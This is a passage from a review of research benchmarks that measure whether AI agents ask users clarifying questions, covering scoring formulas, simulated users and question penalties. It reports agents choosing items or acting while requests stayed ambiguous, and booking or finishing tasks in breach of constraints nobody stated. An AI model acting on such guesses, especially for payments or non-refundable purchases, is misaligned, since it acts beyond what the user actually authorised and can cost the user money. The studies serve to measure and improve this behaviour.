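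The score depended only on the final state of the website, so Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 successful runs by four of the models. In 69 of them, the agent had picked an item while the request could still be read in at least two ways. GPT-6.1 Terra, the best model, did this in 20 of its 23 successes. Terra asked the user just once in 28 runs, but a developer who saw only its 82% success rate on these tasks might conclude that it handles ambiguity well.

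The guesses don't seem to have been pure luck, though. Terra failed only five of the 28 tasks, so at least 80% of its unresolved choices were right, which is better than a coin toss between two items. It completed all 28 when the instructions spelled out the answer, so asking could have raised its success rate by at most 18 percentage points, and some of that gap may come from misreading the video. Guessing at those odds can be sensible if a mistake puts the wrong tortillas in a cart, but it would be a poor policy for making payments.

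Ning and colleagues tried to make guessing harder by choosing, where possible, details that differ from the app's defaults, so an agent that accepts the default usually fails. They also scored the agents' questions separately from the task result. Even the best agent asked for less than half of the details that only the user could supply. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest precision (77%) but asked for only 24% of those details.

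Some guesses still met the criteria. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of the details that only the user had, but met about 39% of the criteria that depended on them. A test therefore has to check the agent's questions as well as the outcome, and preferably what the agent knew when it committed to an action.

### Estimating the benefit when nobody answers

A user simulator can distort a test by answering too well or by making things up. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no simulator, and agents that asked a question got no reply. It tested five models, each in four kinds of agent software, over 20,160 runs. The 48 tasks, which included file handling, reports and setting access permissions, each had one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing.

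To estimate what a reply would have been worth, the researchers replace the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task:

estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question during the run and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the agent's success rate with full instructions.

Suppose an agent attempts a task three times with incomplete instructions. It succeeds once, fails once, and once asks a question, gets no reply and fails. With full instructions, the agent succeeds in two runs out of three. The failed run in which it asked then counts as 0.67, the success rate with full instructions, instead of 0, and the estimated success rate rises from 33% to 56%.

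This allows agents to be compared without depending on how any particular user answers. But it assumes that one question gets the agent all the missing information, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known it from the start. PersonaCUABench gives good reason to doubt both assumptions, so the estimates are better read as an optimistic case.

The effect depended heavily on what kind of information was missing. Unclear goals lowered the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Missing or ambiguous context mainly increased computation, by about 66,600 tokens per run. Unclear constraints lowered the share of finished tasks by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

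The researchers estimate that answers from the user could recover much of the unfinished work, but most of the constraint violations would remain. This is probably because an agent without a clear goal gets stuck and asks, while one that doesn't know about a constraint can finish without asking. For example, a web agent that hasn't been told the user's spending limit will book a flight without checking the price against it. The scoring is strict in counting constraints that nobody told the agent about, but breaking them causes the user the same problem whether or not the agent knew.

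How often agents asked the user, and how much they could gain by asking, varied more between kinds of agent software than between models. If an agent asks too rarely, changing the software around the model may therefore help more than changing the model.

### Calculating what each missing fact is worth

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) can measure exactly how much a missing fact matters because its tasks have a mathematically best answer. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning problems, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, while an operator knows several facts about the day that the records don't contain.

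A plan that nobody can carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to 1. The value of knowing a fact h is then

Δ = min over plans x of max(loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true).

An agent that doesn't know h can choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, and Δ is that loss.

In an invented example, an agent is choosing a route for a van and doesn't know whether the van has to be back by 10:00. The cheapest route costs €100 and gets it back at 11:00, while another costs €110 and gets it back at 9:50. Taking the cheapest route means a loss of 1 if the deadline exists, and taking the other means a loss of 0.10 if it doesn't. The second route is safer, so knowing about the deadline is worth 0.10. If the same deadline might also apply to a second van, but the best plan already gets that van back at 9:30,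 knowing whether it applies is worth nothing.

Tang and colleagues include such look-alike facts on purpose. A question about the second van's deadline sounds just as sensible, and a human judge might well mark it as relevant. In one of their tasks, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so there is no point in asking about it.

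A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles, one vehicle's earlier deadline is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on rides is worth nothing to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. Unlike the value-of-information rule, this calculation doesn't require estimates of how likely each fact is, but it can give an unlikely fact as much value as a likely one.

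Four current models did well when they had all the facts, with 5% to 28% of their first plans impossible to carry out. That share rose to between 58% and 98% when they had to ask the user for information. The best model's average loss rose from 0.03 to 0.60, so the main problem was getting the information rather than planning with it.

The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't, with a gap of 5 to 11 percentage points for each model. They did only slightly better than an agent that chooses its questions without considering the plan. On large problems, asking more questions didn't fix the first plan.

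Most plans became workable after the operator rejected them and the agent revised them once or twice. Models that had asked very different questions ended up with similar final results, so a test that scores only the final result would miss the difference in their questions. This difference matters most when a web agent has only one attempt, such as when it buys a non-refundable ticket.

### Users who never tire

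Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, and compared these people with an ordinary simulator. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in both cases. The table gives the share of plans that were impossible to carry out.

| | Simulated operator | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, with all facts given | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| First plan, when the agent has to ask | 48.5% | 32.9% |
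| Last plan, when the agent has to ask | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The agent looked worse at asking and slightly better at recovering with the simulator than with people. The difference in recovery fits how each replied to a wrong plan, since people left out the fact that would correct the plan 43% of the time and the simulator only 7%. Tang and colleagues built a more realistic simulator from the human sessions and used it to get their results for the four models.

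Li and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study in which 451 people took over from the simulated customers in tau-bench. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. An agent that performs well with simulated customers may be unprepared for a person who gives a vague reply such as "the usual" or "whatever's cheapest".

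Simulators can also be less helpful than people. The operators in Ask2Decide answer only questions about specific objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?", even though that might be the best question to ask a real dispatcher. In EgoUseBench, by contrast, the reply is the same however the agent words its question, so a muddled question works as well as a clear one.

The simulated users in these tests don't get tired or annoyed by repeated questions, or leave in the middle of a task. The results therefore show the benefits of asking but omit most of the drawbacks. Experiments with real users have measured some of these drawbacks, though rarely for clarifying questions.

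### The hidden price of a question

Every test that counts questions against an agent has to set a price, even if nobody states it. Ask-F1 contains one. Suppose an agent has asked n questions about a task with k missing facts, and h of the questions each brought in a different fact. Precision is h/n and recall is h/k, so

Ask-F1 = 2h ÷ (n + k).

In the earlier example with 50 questions, this gives 8 ÷ 55, or 14.5%. One more question raises the expected score if its chance of getting a new fact is greater than h ÷ (n + k), which is half the current Ask-F1. An agent at 60% therefore raises its expected score by asking any question with more than a 30% chance of getting a new fact. This threshold is the same whether the missing fact is a sort order or the recipient of a payment, and whether the user is idle or in a meeting.

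Trinh and colleagues weighted questions differently in training, adding 0.3 to the reward for a useful question and subtracting 0.1 for a useless one. On these rewards alone, an agent breaks even when a quarter of its questions are useful (0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1). The final reward for finding more of the facts makes asking worthwhile even when a smaller share is useful. Other experimenters set limits instead. PersonaCUABench allows five questions per task, Ask2Decide allows the operator 15 messages, and in EgoUseBench a question uses up one of 20 steps.

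None of these penalties is based on measurements of how much an interruption burdens a person. It would be more useful for researchers to report the number of questions and the gain from them separately, as Pu and colleagues do, so that developers can apply their own penalty. They could also publish results for several levels of questioning, since the ranking of agents may reverse as the penalty per question rises.

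### Why agents can ask too little and still not benefit from asking more

HiL-Bench and iPrefBench suggest that agents ask too little, but forcing Astra to ask in PersonaCUABench didn't help. Both can be true because agents ask too few of the questions that would have changed the outcome, and a rule that forces them to ask mostly produces questions that wouldn't have.

In an invented set of 100 tasks, 20 lack a fact that the agent needs. By default, the agent asks for the fact in five of these and fails the other 15, so it asks too little. If forced to ask in every task, it gets the missing fact in perhaps three of those 15, because it hadn't noticed that anything was missing. The answers also cause it to fail three of the 80 tasks where nothing was missing. The agent asks far more questions but completes the same number of tasks.

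The experiments support each part of this account. In Ask2Decide, models uncovered facts that didn't matter almost as often as facts that did. In PersonaCUABench, asking questions when the instructions were already complete turned some successes into failures. Asking looks better in HiL-Bench because every task is impossible without the missing facts, and an irrelevant question gets a harmless reply.

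Prompting an agent to ask questions can help. When Ning and colleagues added a separate clarification phase, agents asked for more of the information that only the user had and completed more tasks, although a larger share of their questions was unnecessary. Each missing detail in iPrefBench has one intended value, and the simulator answers from a fixed profile. Asking more questions is more likely to help when information is missing and the answers are reliable.

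The agent then has to use the answer. When agents working on information tasks in PersonaCUABench asked about a requirement the user had left out, they met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30%). When the original instructions stated the same requirements, agents met them 61% of the time.
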